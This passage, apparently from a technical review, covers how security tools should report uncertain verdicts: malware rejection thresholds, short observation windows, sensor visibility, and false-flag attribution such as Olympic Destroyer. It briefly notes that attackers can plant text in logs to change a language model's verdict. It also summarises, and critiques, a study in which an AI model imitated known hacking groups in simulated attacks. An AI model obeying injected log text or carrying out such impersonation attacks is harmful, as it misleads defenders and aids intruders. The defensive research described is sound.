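| Apps from 2014–2018, 10,000 features | 237 | 242 | 120 |
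| Apps from 2014–2018, 379 features | 585 | 592 | 583 |

A higher penalty for rejecting usually reduced rejections, but the choice of features mattered much more. The rewards may partly explain this. With only two possible answers, switching to the other answer would always earn more than rejecting. It would earn 5 points instead of 0.4 when the likely answer is wrong, and −5 instead of −50.1 when it is right. The number of rejections must therefore depend on how training went as well as on the penalty. A team that needs a fixed workload would do better to set a daily limit on rejections.

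### The time that rejected files take

Transcendent's 26 rejected apps a day are within the 80 that an average company can review, according to an often-cited estimate. If each app took 15 minutes, they would occupy one analyst for six and a half hours. The workload grows with the number of apps. McFadden and colleagues cite an upper estimate of 10,000 new apps a day for Google's app store. Rejecting 15% of them would create 1,500 reviews a day, nearly 19 times what the average company can handle.

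Barbero and colleagues also tried setting the thresholds to reject as few apps as possible while keeping an F1 score of at least 0.8 on the calibration data. Rejections then stayed below 10% as the apps changed, but the system accepted more wrong verdicts. This setting suits a team with few analysts, as long as they know that accepted verdicts are less reliable than under the stricter thresholds.

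*EGAMA-RC* (Nti, 2026) reports a larger reduction for a system that can accept a verdict, send it for review, escalate it or flag the file as possibly new. With a fixed cut-off for novelty, the system flagged all 8,790 test files in one dataset, although its classifier labelled nearly all of them correctly. After Nti adjusted the settings, the share of files needing review across three datasets fell from 35.35% to 6.88%, and only 0.14% of the accepted verdicts were wrong.

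These figures probably overstate the system's performance. The main test divided files at random, so the training data could include files as recent as those in the test. The novelty score is calculated from the classifier's probabilities and the disagreement between models, not from the file's features, so a new file that every model confidently mislabels could look familiar. Even at a review rate of 6.88%, 10,000 files a day would produce 688 reviews, and Nti did not test how long analysts took or whether they reached better decisions.

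### What a novelty warning can establish

A novelty warning shows that a file's features, or the classifier's response to them, are unusual compared with the training data. It doesn't show that the file is malicious or that an attacker has invented anything. A harmless program can trigger the warning if its developers used a new tool or added an unusual function. The Android test suggests that this happens often. FARM's test can't show how often it happens, because it included only malware.

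Changes in harmless software may reduce a classifier's accuracy less than changes in malware do. Barbero and colleagues reached this conclusion, and *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (Kalný, Jureček and Stamp, 2026) describes another study with the same finding, though both studies used the same Android dataset. But harmless files still take up analysts' time when the system rejects them.

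Analysts can conclude even less from the absence of a warning. An attacker can build a new attack from familiar parts, as the vobfus result suggests. Drebin's nonconformity score treats distance from the boundary as a sign that an app is typical, so a new malicious app that falls far on the harmless side gets high credibility. A display should therefore show "no unusual features found" rather than "known file type" or a green tick.

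*Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (Alharbi and Syed, 2026) proposes a display that shows these judgements separately. Each file would have a priority based on its probability of being malicious, a separate flag if it looks unfamiliar, and a note if that week's files as a whole differ from the calibration data. Alharbi and Syed have published a plan for testing the design but no results. One weakness is that the flag wouldn't change a file's priority. An unfamiliar file with a 5% probability of being malicious would stay near the bottom of the queue, so analysts would need a way to list the flagged files separately.

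An analyst can examine one unfamiliar file, but an unusual week of files suggests that the classifier needs attention. Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, found that retraining only when the files change in this way gave accuracy close to that of retraining at regular intervals, with far fewer retrained models. Retraining requires correct labels for recent files, so a SOC should save the labels its analysts assign to rejected files and use them to train the next version of the classifier.

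## Judging an attack from a short observation window

A malware classifier gets the whole file at once, but an attack unfolds over minutes or weeks, and a tool may have to judge it from the first few events. Suppose that one alert in 100 of a certain kind comes from an attack, so the odds of an attack are 1 to 99. The tool then sees several suspicious events, each three times as likely during an attack as during normal work. By Bayes' rule, each event triples the odds:

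odds after n events = 3ⁿ / 99

| Suspicious events | Odds of an attack | Probability of an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| 2 | 9 to 99 | 8% |
| 4 | 81 to 99 | 45% |
| 6 | 729 to 99 | 88% |

A team that uses the 9% threshold from Chowdhury and Tanvir's cost rule would close this case after two events. One more event would raise the probability to 21%, and the team would escalate the case.

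The formula works only if the events are independent, but log entries often share a cause, as the Illinois alerts did. If a script writes two log entries each time it runs, six entries count as only three independent events, and the probability is 21% instead of 88%. If all six entries come from a single run, the probability is 3%. A tool should count separate causes rather than log entries.

### Naming a technique from kernel records

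*A Graph-Based Approach for Mapping Kernel-Level Telemetry to MITRE ATT&CK* (Lupinacci, Blefari and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can name an attack technique from records made in the kernel, the core of an operating system. The researchers used Linux to run 347 tests from Atomic Red Team, a public library of small simulated attacks. Each test is labelled with the ATT&CK technique it imitates.

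The tests produced an average of more than 62,000 lines of records each, too many for most of the models to read. The researchers' software, Trace2ATT&CK, works out which process started which and reduces the records to a graph of commands. It also hides any technique identifiers in the commands, because they would give away the answer. A model then reads the graph and lists five candidate techniques, each with a confidence score and a reason.

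The researchers ran seven models of 8 to 120 billion parameters on their own machines. The best was gpt-oss-120b, which also received relevant passages from ATT&CK. Its five candidates included the right technique in 67% of tests, and the right sub-technique in 46% of the 214 tests that had one. Claude Sonnet 5, a commercial cloud model, reached 91% and 75%.

These results make the models look more useful than they are, because an analyst would still have to choose among five candidates. The tests are also public, so they may have been in the models' training data. The software received only data from periods when an attack was known to have happened, so the study doesn't show how well the software would distinguish attacks from normal work. The researchers evaluated the ranking of the candidates but not whether the confidence scores were calibrated.

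### Why one command can fit several techniques

Attackers can use the same program for different techniques. An ordinary network utility can download a hacking tool, which is Ingress Tool Transfer (T1105), or send stolen files out, which may be Exfiltration Over Alternative Protocol (T1048). If the record shows only that the program contacted an outside server, both labels fit. The next few commands may show which is correct, for example if the attacker runs a newly downloaded file.

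Trace2ATT&CK can also remove the detail needed to tell two techniques apart. When a graph exceeds 15,000 characters, it switches to a shorter version that keeps each program's name and option flags but drops the rest of the command, such as file names and addresses. Analysts should be able to see when this has happened, because the shortening may be the only reason for a model's uncertainty.

Even the right technique may not settle whether the activity is an attack. Feffer, Cunningham and Sundar (2025), in *Ambiguous Techniques*, give the example of System Network Configuration Discovery (T1016), since administrators look up network settings as well as intruders. They recommend three kinds of context:

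- intelligence about threats to the organisation or its industry
- other techniques seen before, during or after the event
- details of the event itself, such as who acted, what they did, when and where

A tool may have to wait for later techniques to appear, but it can often check the user's privileges or the server's purpose immediately.

### Completed and failed attacks

Lupinacci and colleagues argue that longer command sequences make techniques easier to tell apart, but they did not report accuracy by sequence length. The closest evidence is their comparison of 166 tests that ran to completion with 181 that failed, usually because of missing software or permissions. The table shows how often the right answer was among the five candidates when the models received passages from ATT&CK.

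| | Technique, completed | Technique, failed | Sub-technique, completed | Sub-technique, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 64% | 69% | 60% | 31% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 69% | 62% | 41% | 23% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 56% | 45% | 28% | 17% |
| Foundation-Sec 8B | 52% | 50% | 37% | 33% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 47% | 47% | 37% | 26% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 42% | 35% | 20% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 32B | 38% | 36% | 16% | 8% |

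On average, failure lowered the score by about 3.5 percentage points for techniques and 12.5 points for sub-techniques. This is another reason for a tool to show the broader label first when it has little evidence.

The comparison is only a rough guide to short observation windows. The failed tests used different attacks from the completed ones and may have been harder to label. Failed commands still appear in the records, so a failed test can contain more evidence than the first minute of a successful one. A better experiment would cut the same recording after one command, then two, then five, and measure accuracy and calibration each time.

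### When sensors see only part of an attack

A tool can monitor a network for hours and still detect little if its sensors are in the wrong places. In *Prefix Visibility Ratio*, Naït-Abdesselam, Lahlou and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in carpet bombing, an attack that floods a network by spreading traffic over many of its addresses. Each address may receive too little traffic to raise an alarm, even though the total overloads the shared connection.

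Their ratio measures how much of the attack the sensors on individual machines can see:

Prefix Visibility Ratio = attacked addresses with a working sensor / all attacked addresses

Suppose a network has 200 active addresses, 100 of which have sensors, and an attacker floods 50 addresses. The share of attacked addresses with sensors is 10% if five of the 50 have them and 90% if 45 do. Sensor coverage of the whole network is 50% in both cases, so a display that gave only that figure would hide the difference.

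The defender doesn't know which addresses are under attack, so the researchers' detector, VANTA, has to estimate the ratio. It learns how much traffic the router normally sends to each address, picks out the addresses with unusually high traffic, and checks which of them have sensors. It then decides how much weight to give the sensors' evidence:

sensor weight = (ratio − 0.10) / 0.70 × confidence in the estimate

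The fraction can't go below 0 or above 1. Evidence from the router gets the remaining weight. For example, a ratio of 45% gives a fraction of 0.5, so with a confidence of 0.8 the sensors get 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% of the weight and the router gets 60%. When the ratio is 10% or less, the sensors get no weight, so a lack of sensor data doesn't count as a sign that nothing is wrong.

In 2,160 simulated runs, each evaluated on five seconds of normal traffic and ten of attack, VANTA flagged 93.5% of the attack seconds and 1.5% of the normal ones. The estimated ratio was within five percentage points of the true one in 91% of runs. At that 1.5% false-alarm rate, a detector that judged every second of a normal day separately would raise about 1,300 false alarms.

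No experiment tested VANTA without its visibility estimate, so the results don't show that the estimate is what made VANTA work. The researchers compared VANTA with simplified versions of three earlier detectors, which saw data only from addresses with sensors, while VANTA also had the router's data. VANTA did much better when the researchers set the ratio to 1%, but two of the three detectors did better than VANTA at 5%.

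### The 21 runs with no alert

In 21 runs, VANTA raised no alert during the attack. Naït-Abdesselam and colleagues examined these runs separately and found that in nine of them, the router score, the combined score and the estimated ratio all stayed at exactly zero. They did not identify the cause but kept these runs in their main results. Leaving them out would raise the share of attack seconds flagged only from 93.5% to 93.9%.

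The other 12 were genuine detection failures. Most occurred with 51 active addresses and the ratio set to 5%. Under the study's rounding rules, only three addresses then had sensors, and the attack hit either one or all three, depending on its size. VANTA did better at 1%, where often no attacked address had a sensor. Its alarm rule may be one reason. A router score of 0.33 triggers an alert when VANTA estimates that no attacked address has a sensor, but the score must reach 0.40 when it estimates that a few do, unless the sensors' own evidence is strong.

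The nine all-zero runs also show that a display needs to explain what a zero means. VANTA sets the ratio to zero both when none of the attacked addresses has a sensor and when it finds no attacked addresses. The software records which case applies, so a display should show that label beside the number. If every score is exactly zero, the display should also warn that data may be missing.

### Quiet periods during an attack

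A short window can also fall between bursts of attack activity. For *Residual Observability and Attack Detectability in Encrypted OPC UA Traffic*, Ha, Beuster and colleagues (2026) recorded about 42 hours of encrypted traffic between industrial machines and divided it into five-second windows. They labelled every window from the first burst of an attack to the last as "attack", including the quiet windows between bursts.

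They ran four kinds of attack, each at four levels of activity. The table shows the share of "attack" windows that contained a burst and the share of all "attack" windows that a typical detector flagged.

| Attack | With a burst, highest activity | With a burst, lowest activity | Flagged, all levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring the server's data | 100% | 38% | 86% |
| Flooding the server with update requests | 94% | 65% | 92% |
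| Holding many secure connections open | 92% | 21% | 69% |
| Sending complex data-path requests | 90% | 25% | 83% |

At the lowest activity level, nearly four in five "attack" windows for the secure-connection attack contained no burst. The detectors caught almost every burst of this attack at every level, so the 69% mostly reflects missed windows that had no burst. A buyer who saw only that figure might wrongly conclude that the detectors often miss the attack itself.

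Labeling quiet windows as part of an attack makes sense because the attacker may still hold connections open and the traffic may not have returned to normal. At the lowest level of the data-exploring attack, the detectors flagged 62% of all windows, although only 38% contained a burst. Even if they flagged every window with a burst, they must also have flagged more than a third of the quiet ones, compared with a 5% false-alarm rate on normal traffic.

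A tool that reports "no attack" after one five-second window may therefore have observed only a pause in an ongoing attack. If bursts fell at random in 21% of windows, the tool would need 13 windows, or 65 seconds, for a 95% chance of observing at least one burst. Real bursts come in groups with pauses between them, so the observation window should be longer than the longest pause the team expects.

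### Waiting for evidence or acting now

A cumulative-sum detector combines evidence over time instead of judging each window separately. Das and Ganguly (2026), in *OT-DETECT*, use one to detect attacks that tamper with the sensor readings of physical systems such as power grids. It updates a running total S after each observation:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + Xₜ)

X is the logarithm of how many times more likely an observation is during an attack than in normal operation. The detector keeps a running total of X and raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold, h. Suspicious observations raise the total and ordinary ones lower it. The total can't fall below zero, so a long quiet period doesn't make a later attack harder to detect.

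Suppose that 30% of events are suspicious during an attack and 10% are suspicious in normal work. Each suspicious event adds ln(0.3/0.1) = 1.10 to a running total, and each ordinary one subtracts about 0.25. Starting from zero, the total reaches a threshold of 3 after three suspicious events in a row, and a threshold of 6 after six. In normal work, the chance that three given events are all suspicious is 1 in 1,000, and for six it is 1 in a million. But during an attack the total rises by only about 0.15 per event on average, so doubling the threshold also increases the typical delay from about 20 events to about 40.

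Das and Ganguly proved upper limits for both sides of this trade-off. Over a fixed period without an attack,

probability of a false alarm ≤ 2 × exp(−h² / 8V)

where V measures how much the scores fluctuate over that period. If the limit is 20% at one threshold, doubling the threshold reduces it to 0.02%. The limit on the average delay grows roughly in proportion to the threshold, so it about doubles.

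The proof assumes that the total doesn't tend to rise in normal operation and that observations during an attack point to one strongly enough on average. When each observation provides only weak evidence, there may be no threshold that satisfies both limits in the time available. If an attacker pauses between bursts, the total can fall back towards zero, so it may never reach a high threshold and trigger an alarm.

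Waiting for more evidence is also risky. In the Illinois intrusion, the attacker had nearly three and a half hours after the first alert to guess passwords elsewhere. A team could require little evidence for steps that are easy to reverse, such as collecting more logs, and stronger evidence for disconnecting a server.

### "Nothing found" and "not enough seen"

The absence of an alert is evidence only if the tool would probably have raised one during an attack. Bayes' rule gives the effect on the odds:

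likelihood ratio of no alert = chance of no alert during an attack / chance of no alert otherwise

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance of an attack, and the tool raises false alarms in 1% of normal windows. If the tool detects 90% of attacks, the likelihood ratio for a window with no alert is 0.10 / 0.99, which lowers the probability of an attack to about 1%. If missing sensors mean that the tool detects only 10% of attacks, the ratio is 0.90 / 0.99 and the probability falls only to about 9%. The tool should label the first result "nothing found" and the second "not enough seen", but many screens would show "no threats detected" for both.

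A tool can also miss evidence because not all of it fits into the tool's language model. When Lupinacci and colleagues gave gpt-oss-120b the full graph instead of the reduced one, it returned no answer in nearly half the tests because the input was too long. Every test was an attack, so a display that reported those empty answers as "no technique found" would be wrong.

One way to recognise missing evidence is to list in advance what a verdict needs. *Minimum Telemetry Requirements*, from MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, defines the smallest set of log sources and fields needed to detect an ambiguous technique. A tool could compare that list with the logs that arrived during the window and show "not enough seen" if something essential was missing. It should also distinguish machines that never had a sensor from those whose sensor has just stopped reporting, because an attacker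 may have switched that sensor off.

The Center also rates log sources with *Telemetry Confidence Scoring*, which combines fidelity, noise level, timeliness, context, coverage, robustness and cost. Seven companies, including Microsoft and CrowdStrike, helped validate the method, according to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026). The score is useful for deciding which logs to collect, but an analyst shouldn't read it as confidence in a verdict. The cost of a log source has no bearing on whether an attack happened, and a source with an excellent score may have been offline during the observation window.

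### What a tool could report

Analysts would find it easier to judge a verdict from a short observation window if the screen showed five things beside it. The table's last column gives the evidence for each from the four experimental and mathematical studies above. None of these studies tested whether such a display helps analysts make better decisions.

| What to show | Example | Evidence so far |
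|---|---|---|
| Window length | "02:10 to 02:14" | Untested: no study compared window lengths |
| Event count | "Six events, three separate causes" | Untested |
| Missing sensors | "Sensors on about 3 of 51 attacked addresses" | Accurate estimates in most simulated runs |
| How the verdict moved | "8% after two events, 45% after four" | Proven limits for a running total, but no test of showing its history |
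| When to check again | "At 02:30, when the mail server's logs arrive" | Untested |

The history of an alert's probability is useful because two alerts at 45% can need different responses. One may have risen from 8% as suspicious events arrived, while the other may have fallen from 90% as the activity turned out to be routine. A cumulative-sum detector keeps only its latest total, so the tool would have to save the earlier values.

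The next check should happen when new evidence could change the decision. That might be when a delayed batch of logs arrives, when an expected pause between bursts has passed, or when a scheduled task runs, since Trace2ATT&CK can miss a program that an attacker leaves for the system's scheduler to start later. A fixed delay, such as the five minutes that Google's triage agent waits by default, is simpler but may end before any of these happens.

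For the example at the start of this section, the display after four events could read:

> The estimated probability of an attack is 45%, up from 8% two minutes ago. Four suspicious events with separate causes occurred between 02:10 and 02:14. There is not yet enough data to judge, because the mail server's logs are missing. They should arrive at 02:30, which would be a good time to check again. One more independent event of this kind would raise the estimate to 71%.

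## Evidence planted to mislead: naming the attacker

More evidence usually improves a verdict, but not if the attacker planted it. Attackers create false flags by borrowing the tools and techniques of other groups or countries, as *A Comprehensive Survey of Advanced Persistent Threat Attribution* (2024) describes.

### Suspects in three countries

On 9 February 2018, around the time of the opening ceremony, malware that researchers named Olympic Destroyer struck computers supporting the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. It stole passwords, used them to spread to other machines, and erased files. According to *OlympicDestroyer is here to trick the industry*, a Securelist report by the Russian security company Kaspersky, Wi-Fi failed, visitors couldn't print their tickets because the official website was down, and ski gates and lifts stopped at one resort.

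Later that month, Cisco Talos, the threat research team of the American company Cisco, reviewed clues that pointed to three countries.

| Clue in the malware | Suspect | How another group could have left it |
|---|---|---|
| A file name similar to some from a theft at a Bangladeshi bank | Lazarus (North Korea) | By copying it from a published report |
| A routine that erases only the start of large files | Lazarus (North Korea) | By imitating the published routine |
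| 18.5% of its code in common with a tool for stealing passwords | APT3 (China) | By using Mimikatz, the free program behind that tool |
| A function for generating encryption keys | APT10 (China) | Unclear, since researchers had seen it only in APT10's malware |
| Ways of spreading and stealing passwords similar to those of NotPetya, a destructive attack in 2017 | NotPetya's authors (Russia) | By using Mimikatz and ordinary Windows tools |

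The malware also contained unused fragments of EternalBlue, an attack tool that NotPetya had used. Talos thought the fragments were probably planted to mislead analysts. Microsoft reported that the malware might use a related tool, then withdrew the claim a few days later.

Talos found the clues contradictory and named nobody. Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* reached a similar conclusion, because small pieces of shared code linked the malware to many unrelated groups.

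### How Kaspersky caught the forgery

The strongest clue pointed to Lazarus. Most Windows programs contain a "Rich header", a hidden record that Microsoft's development software adds. It lists the tools used to build the program, their versions and how many items each one produced. The Rich header in Olympic Destroyer's wiper, the part that erased files, was identical to the one in a Lazarus program. Kaspersky's similarity system reported a 100% match with Lazarus and no overlap with any other file known to Kaspersky, harmless or malicious.

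Some of Kaspersky's researchers doubted the result because other facts didn't fit. Lazarus protected its hidden programs with passwords of at least 30 characters, whereas Olympic Destroyer used "123". North Korea also had little reason to disrupt a ceremony that its leader's sister was attending. The researchers therefore compared the record with the program it was supposed to describe, and published the steps on Securelist:

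1. They decoded the record, which mostly listed tools from Visual Studio 6, an old version of Microsoft's software.
2. They found that the wiper referred to a Windows file that didn't exist in the days of that version, and that its start-up code came from Visual Studio 2010.
3. They built a nearly identical program with the 2010 version, and its record was completely different.

The attackers must have copied the record from a Lazarus program. Kaspersky found another copy of the wiper with a record that looked genuine. The attackers had removed a 60-minute delay from that copy, so they were probably in a hurry and forgot to add the false record.

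The researchers could test the build record because it described the rest of the file. They couldn't test the file name this way, because nothing in the malware could show whether someone had copied it. Software could automatically check whether a build record fits its own program, which is different from checking whether the record matches another file.

Exposing the forgery did not reveal who was behind it. Kaspersky noted that the attackers had used hosting services previously used by Sofacy, a Russian-speaking group also called APT28. But it thought someone might be framing Sofacy too. It also considered whether Lazarus had planted a false clue against itself, but found this unlikely. The Japan Times (2018) quoted Kaspersky researcher Vitaly Kamluk as saying that attribution was "getting impossible".

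### The official answer

A few weeks after the attack, The Washington Post cited two anonymous American officials who blamed Russian military spies. Kaspersky dismissed such reports as rumours because nobody could verify them. In October 2020, however, the American and British governments publicly blamed Russian military intelligence too.

The US Department of Justice (2020) indicted six officers of Unit 74455 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, which security researchers call Sandworm. Prosecutors allege that two of the officers developed parts of Olympic Destroyer, and that the group had spent months studying Lazarus malware to imitate it. The alleged motive was revenge for a ban on Russian athletes competing under their own flag, which followed a state-sponsored doping scheme. The department noted in its press release, *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with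 Worldwide Deployment* (2020), that the charges were only accusations.

The UK government's *UK exposes series of Russian cyber attacks against Olympic and Paralympic Games* (2020) said that the GRU had tried to pass itself off as North Korean and Chinese hackers. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had "high confidence" that the GRU unit was "almost certainly (95%+)" behind this attack and eight others. The statement gave likelihood and analytic confidence in the same sentence, which ICD 203 forbids American analysts from doing.

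Neither government explained how it had identified the unit. The indictment contains details that nobody could get from the malware, such as which officer wrote a particular deceptive email and on what day. Talos had warned in 2018 that organisations with intercepted communications or human sources might be the least willing to share that evidence. An AI tool that reads only malware and public reports doesn't have it, so a 95% score from such a tool would need a very different justification.

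The indictment also attributes NotPetya to Unit 74455. If the official account is correct, the similarities to NotPetya pointed to the right unit, even though any competent attacker could have copied them. A clue that is easy to forge may still be genuine, so a tool should label it "easy to copy" instead of "false".

### Why an exact match can be weak evidence

The possibility of forgery lowers a clue's likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule. Someone else's attack can contain the clue by coincidence or because the attacker forged it, so

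likelihood ratio = chance if the group did it / (chance of coincidence + chance of forgery)

Suppose a certain build record appears in 80% of Group K's attacks and, by coincidence, in one in 10,000 attacks by others. Before seeing the record, an analyst thinks there is a 5% chance that Group K is responsible. The updated probability depends heavily on how often other attackers would forge the record.

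| Attacks by others with a forged record | Likelihood ratio | Probability that Group K did it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8,000 | 99.8% |
| 2% | 40 | 68% |
| 10% | 8 | 30% |

A closer match makes coincidence less likely, but it doesn't rule out forgery. If 2% of other attacks contain a forged record, the likelihood ratio can't exceed 1 / 0.02 = 50, however close the match is. Kaspersky's 100% match almost ruled out coincidence and left forgery as the main alternative.

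More traces may not help either. Suppose the analyst finds two more, each of which also appears in 80% of Group K's attacks. A tool that treats all three as independent would multiply three likelihood ratios of 40 and return a 99.97% probability that Group K did it. But anyone who forges one trace may forge the others too. If every forger plants all three, the chance of finding them all is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51% if Group K did it and still about 2% if someone else did. The likelihood ratio is then about 26 and the probability 57%, which is lower than after the first trace alone. Kaspersky's researchers were right to be suspicious when the Lazarus match seemed "too good to be true".

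How often attackers forge clues pointing to a group depends partly on how much they know about it. Published reports help defenders recognise Lazarus, but they also show other attackers what to imitate. A little-known habit is stronger evidence until someone publishes it or discovers it by studying enough samples. Nobody has reliable figures for how often attackers forge particular clues, so a tool should show the result for several plausible rates, as the table does.

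An experiment with known culprits shows that copied attack code can confuse a classifier even when nobody intends to frame anyone. *Cyber-Deception and Attribution in Capture-the-Flag Exercises* (Nunes, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2015) used about 10 million recorded attacks from a 2013 hacking contest between 20 teams. The best basic classifier named the right team 37% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. Most errors involved code that several teams had used against the same target. The paper calls this deception, though a team may simply have reused code that worked. Copies also made up almost 90% of all attacks, so they would probably have accounted for most of the errors anyway.

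Accuracy fell to 34% when Nunes and colleagues ignored the copies, keeping only the first team to use each piece of code in the training data. Keeping the three most frequent users of each piece raised accuracy to 42%. A team's choice of what to copy apparently helped to identify it.

### Calibration when the attacker chooses the evidence

Calibration on past cases gives no protection against an attacker who knows which clues a tool relies on and forges a case that looks like the past ones but has a different culprit. Suppose a tool has given 100 attributions a score of 95%, and 95 of them were right. Attackers then forge 20 cases that also score 95%, and the tool names the wrong attacker in all of them. Now only 95 of the 120 attributions, or 79%, are right.

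The team may not notice for years. The official attribution of Olympic Destroyer came 32 months after the attack, and many attacks never get one. Recalibrating the tool on later cases would lower the score for every group, including those nobody had imitated, but it still wouldn't identify the forgeries.

Attackers can also write text into logs that changes a language model's verdict, as Pandey and Bhujang (2026) found in *Poisoning the Watchtower*.

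### An AI model that played five known groups

The people who built Olympic Destroyer allegedly needed months to study Lazarus malware. AI agents may make it much easier to imitate a group's behaviour, though not necessarily its code. In *Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches et al., 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 played five groups, including APT28, APT29 and Lazarus, and attacked simulated networks defended by AI agents. (An APT, or advanced persistent threat, is a capable and patient attacker.) The model succeeded in ten of 20 exercises, and in those, 55% to 80% of the techniques it used appeared in the assigned group's public ATT&CK profile.

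Balassone and colleagues conclude that individuals can now operate like state-sponsored groups, and that this fundamentally undermines attribution based on techniques. Their experiment supports a narrower claim, because they wrote each prompt from a group's ATT&CK page and then compared the results with the same group's profile. The score therefore partly measures how well the model followed a description. Imitating a group this way is still a real risk, because any attacker can read the same page.

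No attribution tool or human analyst tried to name the attacker, so the study doesn't show that the imitation would have fooled either. The match rate is also hard to interpret because the main results don't include match rates for groups other than the assigned one. Many groups share techniques, so a 60% match with the assigned group means little if the same activity also matches another group at 60%.

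The paper also concludes that the imitations could pass for the real groups, which is hard to reconcile with its conclusion that they bore little resemblance to their assigned profiles. The model used only 4% to 34% of the profile techniques that the networks allowed, and it began in the same way whichever group it was imitating. It also lacked the custom malware that helps analysts recognise some of these groups. An analyst might therefore have found several plausible suspects instead of a single convincing but false one.

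The lead authors work for Alias Robotics, which sells AI security agents, although the paper declares no competing interests. They tested one attacking model and mostly one set of supporting software. An early check with different software produced similar match rates for two of the five groups.

Even on a cautious reading, the result weakens techniques as evidence of identity. If attackers can request a group's style in a prompt, forgery becomes more common. If many attackers use the same AI agent without imitating anyone, their behaviour becomes more alike and more matches are coincidental. Both changes reduce the likelihood ratio of a match, so a tool should not keep using weights derived from attacks that people carried out by hand.

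### What an attacker does on a decoy machine

Defenders plant misleading evidence too. A honeypot is a decoy machine that records what intruders do. Since nobody has an ordinary reason to use it, any activity there is suspicious, and the bait an intruder takes may reveal their goal. *Active Deception using Factored Interactive POMDPs to Recognize Cyber Attacker's Intent* (Shinde, Doshi and Setayeshfar, 2020) describes a program that uses bait to infer this goal. At the start, it is unknown whether the intruder wants to steal data, alter data or keep long-term access. After each action, the program updates the probability of each goal and selects what bait to offer next.

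In 30 simulated trials, intruders stayed for an average of 5.9 steps, compared with 4.3 on a machine with no decoys and 3.3 on one that displayed every decoy from the start. The program often identified the intruder's goal within six steps. But when the model gave the intruder a 10% suspicion that decoys were in use, the intruder often left quickly.

Honeypot records may therefore be most informative about intruders who don't suspect a trap. Suspicious ones may leave before revealing much, or stay and pretend to have a different goal. The study didn't test such pretence, because each simulated intruder followed the best plan for its real goal. Its program also identified only the intruders' goals, not the groups behind them. A display could report that an intruder "searched for personal data on a decoy machine for six steps", without stating whether the intruder knew that someone was watching.

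### Showing what else the evidence fits

A tool can show what an attacker would have needed to plant a clue, though it can't estimate how likely the attacker was to do so. Copying a file name requires a published report, while copying a build record requires a malware sample and some specialist knowledge. The tool could display these requirements beside each clue and mark any log text that an outsider could have written. Analysts would then see how much of the case rests on clues that anyone could fake.

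The tool should also count independent sources. Talos, Recorded Future and Kaspersky all noticed similarities to Lazarus, but they had examined the same malware, so one forger could mislead all three. A display that listed "three companies" would overstate the evidence for Lazarus. Kaspersky's records from a hotel server and its network were a separate source, though the same attackers had left those traces too.

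Two sources that agree may not be independent. The wiper without the false record has a creation time of 10:42 on 9 February. The indictment says the attackers launched the wiper at an IT supplier at about 7:42 p.m. Korean time, which is 10:42 GMT. But the indictment doesn't say where its time came from, and prosecutors may have taken it from the file.

*A Formal Approach to Analyzing Cyber-Forensics Evidence* (2018) proposes software that stores each piece of evidence with its source and the analyst's trust in that source. Such a record would make shared origins easier to spot. The software also removes conflicting evidence to reach a conclusion, which would be risky here. The conflict between the build record and the wiper's code exposed the forgery, so analysts need to see conflicts like that.

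A rival explanation is most useful when the display shows how well it fits each finding. For Olympic Destroyer, the comparison might look like this:

| Finding | If Lazarus did it | If another group imitated Lazarus |
|---|---|---|
| The wiping routine resembles one of Lazarus's | Expected | Expected |
| The build record matches a Lazarus program | Expected | Expected |
| The build record doesn't fit the wiper's code | Hard to explain | Expected |
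| The password is "123" | Out of character | Unsurprising |
| Another copy of the wiper has a genuine record | Hard to explain | Likely if the attackers were in a hurry |

The two similarities to Lazarus fit both explanations, so they give an analyst little reason to prefer either one, yet a tool that only measures similarity would base its whole score on them. The other three findings favour imitation. *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) lists a test in which language models classify a clue as intentionally misleading or not, but an analyst can't learn from a yes or no who else could have left the clue.

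*A Comprehensive Survey of Advanced Persistent Threat Attribution* points out that groups sometimes work together. One attack can therefore contain genuine traces of two groups, without any imitation. A tool that has to name a single group would treat some of those traces as errors.

Rival explanations may also agree on part of the answer. In January 2022, attackers posing as Polish hackers defaced Ukrainian government websites. *The Attribution Story of WhisperGate* (2025), named after the malware used in that attack, reports that researchers disagree about which group was responsible but all link the attack to the GRU. A single score for one group would not show that agreement. A tool could instead report, for example, a 90% probability for the GRU and 50% for a particular unit within it, and list the evidence for each judgement separately.

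## Rerunning an assessment, with the same evidence and with some removed

An analyst who doubts a tool's verdict can run the tool again. In a repeat-run test, the evidence stays the same, so only chance can change the answer. In a sensitivity test, the analyst removes some evidence or changes an assumption to see what the answer depends on. Suppose a tool names Group K in all ten repeat runs, but names no one once the analyst deletes one file name. The verdict is repeatable, but it depends on a file name that anyone could have copied.

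Neither test needs token probabilities, which many commercial models no longer provide. Both need extra runs, and both are easy to misread.

### Five copies of one model vote on a file

Karbab (2026), in *Quantifiable Uncertainty*, describes MAGMA, a malware detector with a built-in repeat-run test. It processes each program in five steps:

1. It translates the program's machine code into two readable forms, assembly instructions and an approximation of the source code.
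2. It selects up to five of the program's most complex functions and turns each into a list of numbers, much as ThreatForest does with text.
3. For each function, it retrieves up to ten similar ones from a database of labelled code, half from malware and half from harmless programs.
4. It sends the function and the retrieved examples to five copies of a language model, Gemma 3 27B. Each copy votes "malicious" or "benign".
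5. It calculates two scores from the votes and returns "malicious", "benign" or "uncertain".

All five copies get the same prompt. They run at a temperature of 0.7, so their answers can differ.

The first score, evidence strength, is the share of "malicious" votes multiplied by the similarity of the retrieved examples. The second measures disagreement as the entropy of the votes, in bits:

entropy = −p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂ (1 − p)

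Here p is the share of copies that returned "malicious". If ten copies split 9 to 1, the entropy is 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.47 bits.

| Split of ten votes | Entropy (bits) |
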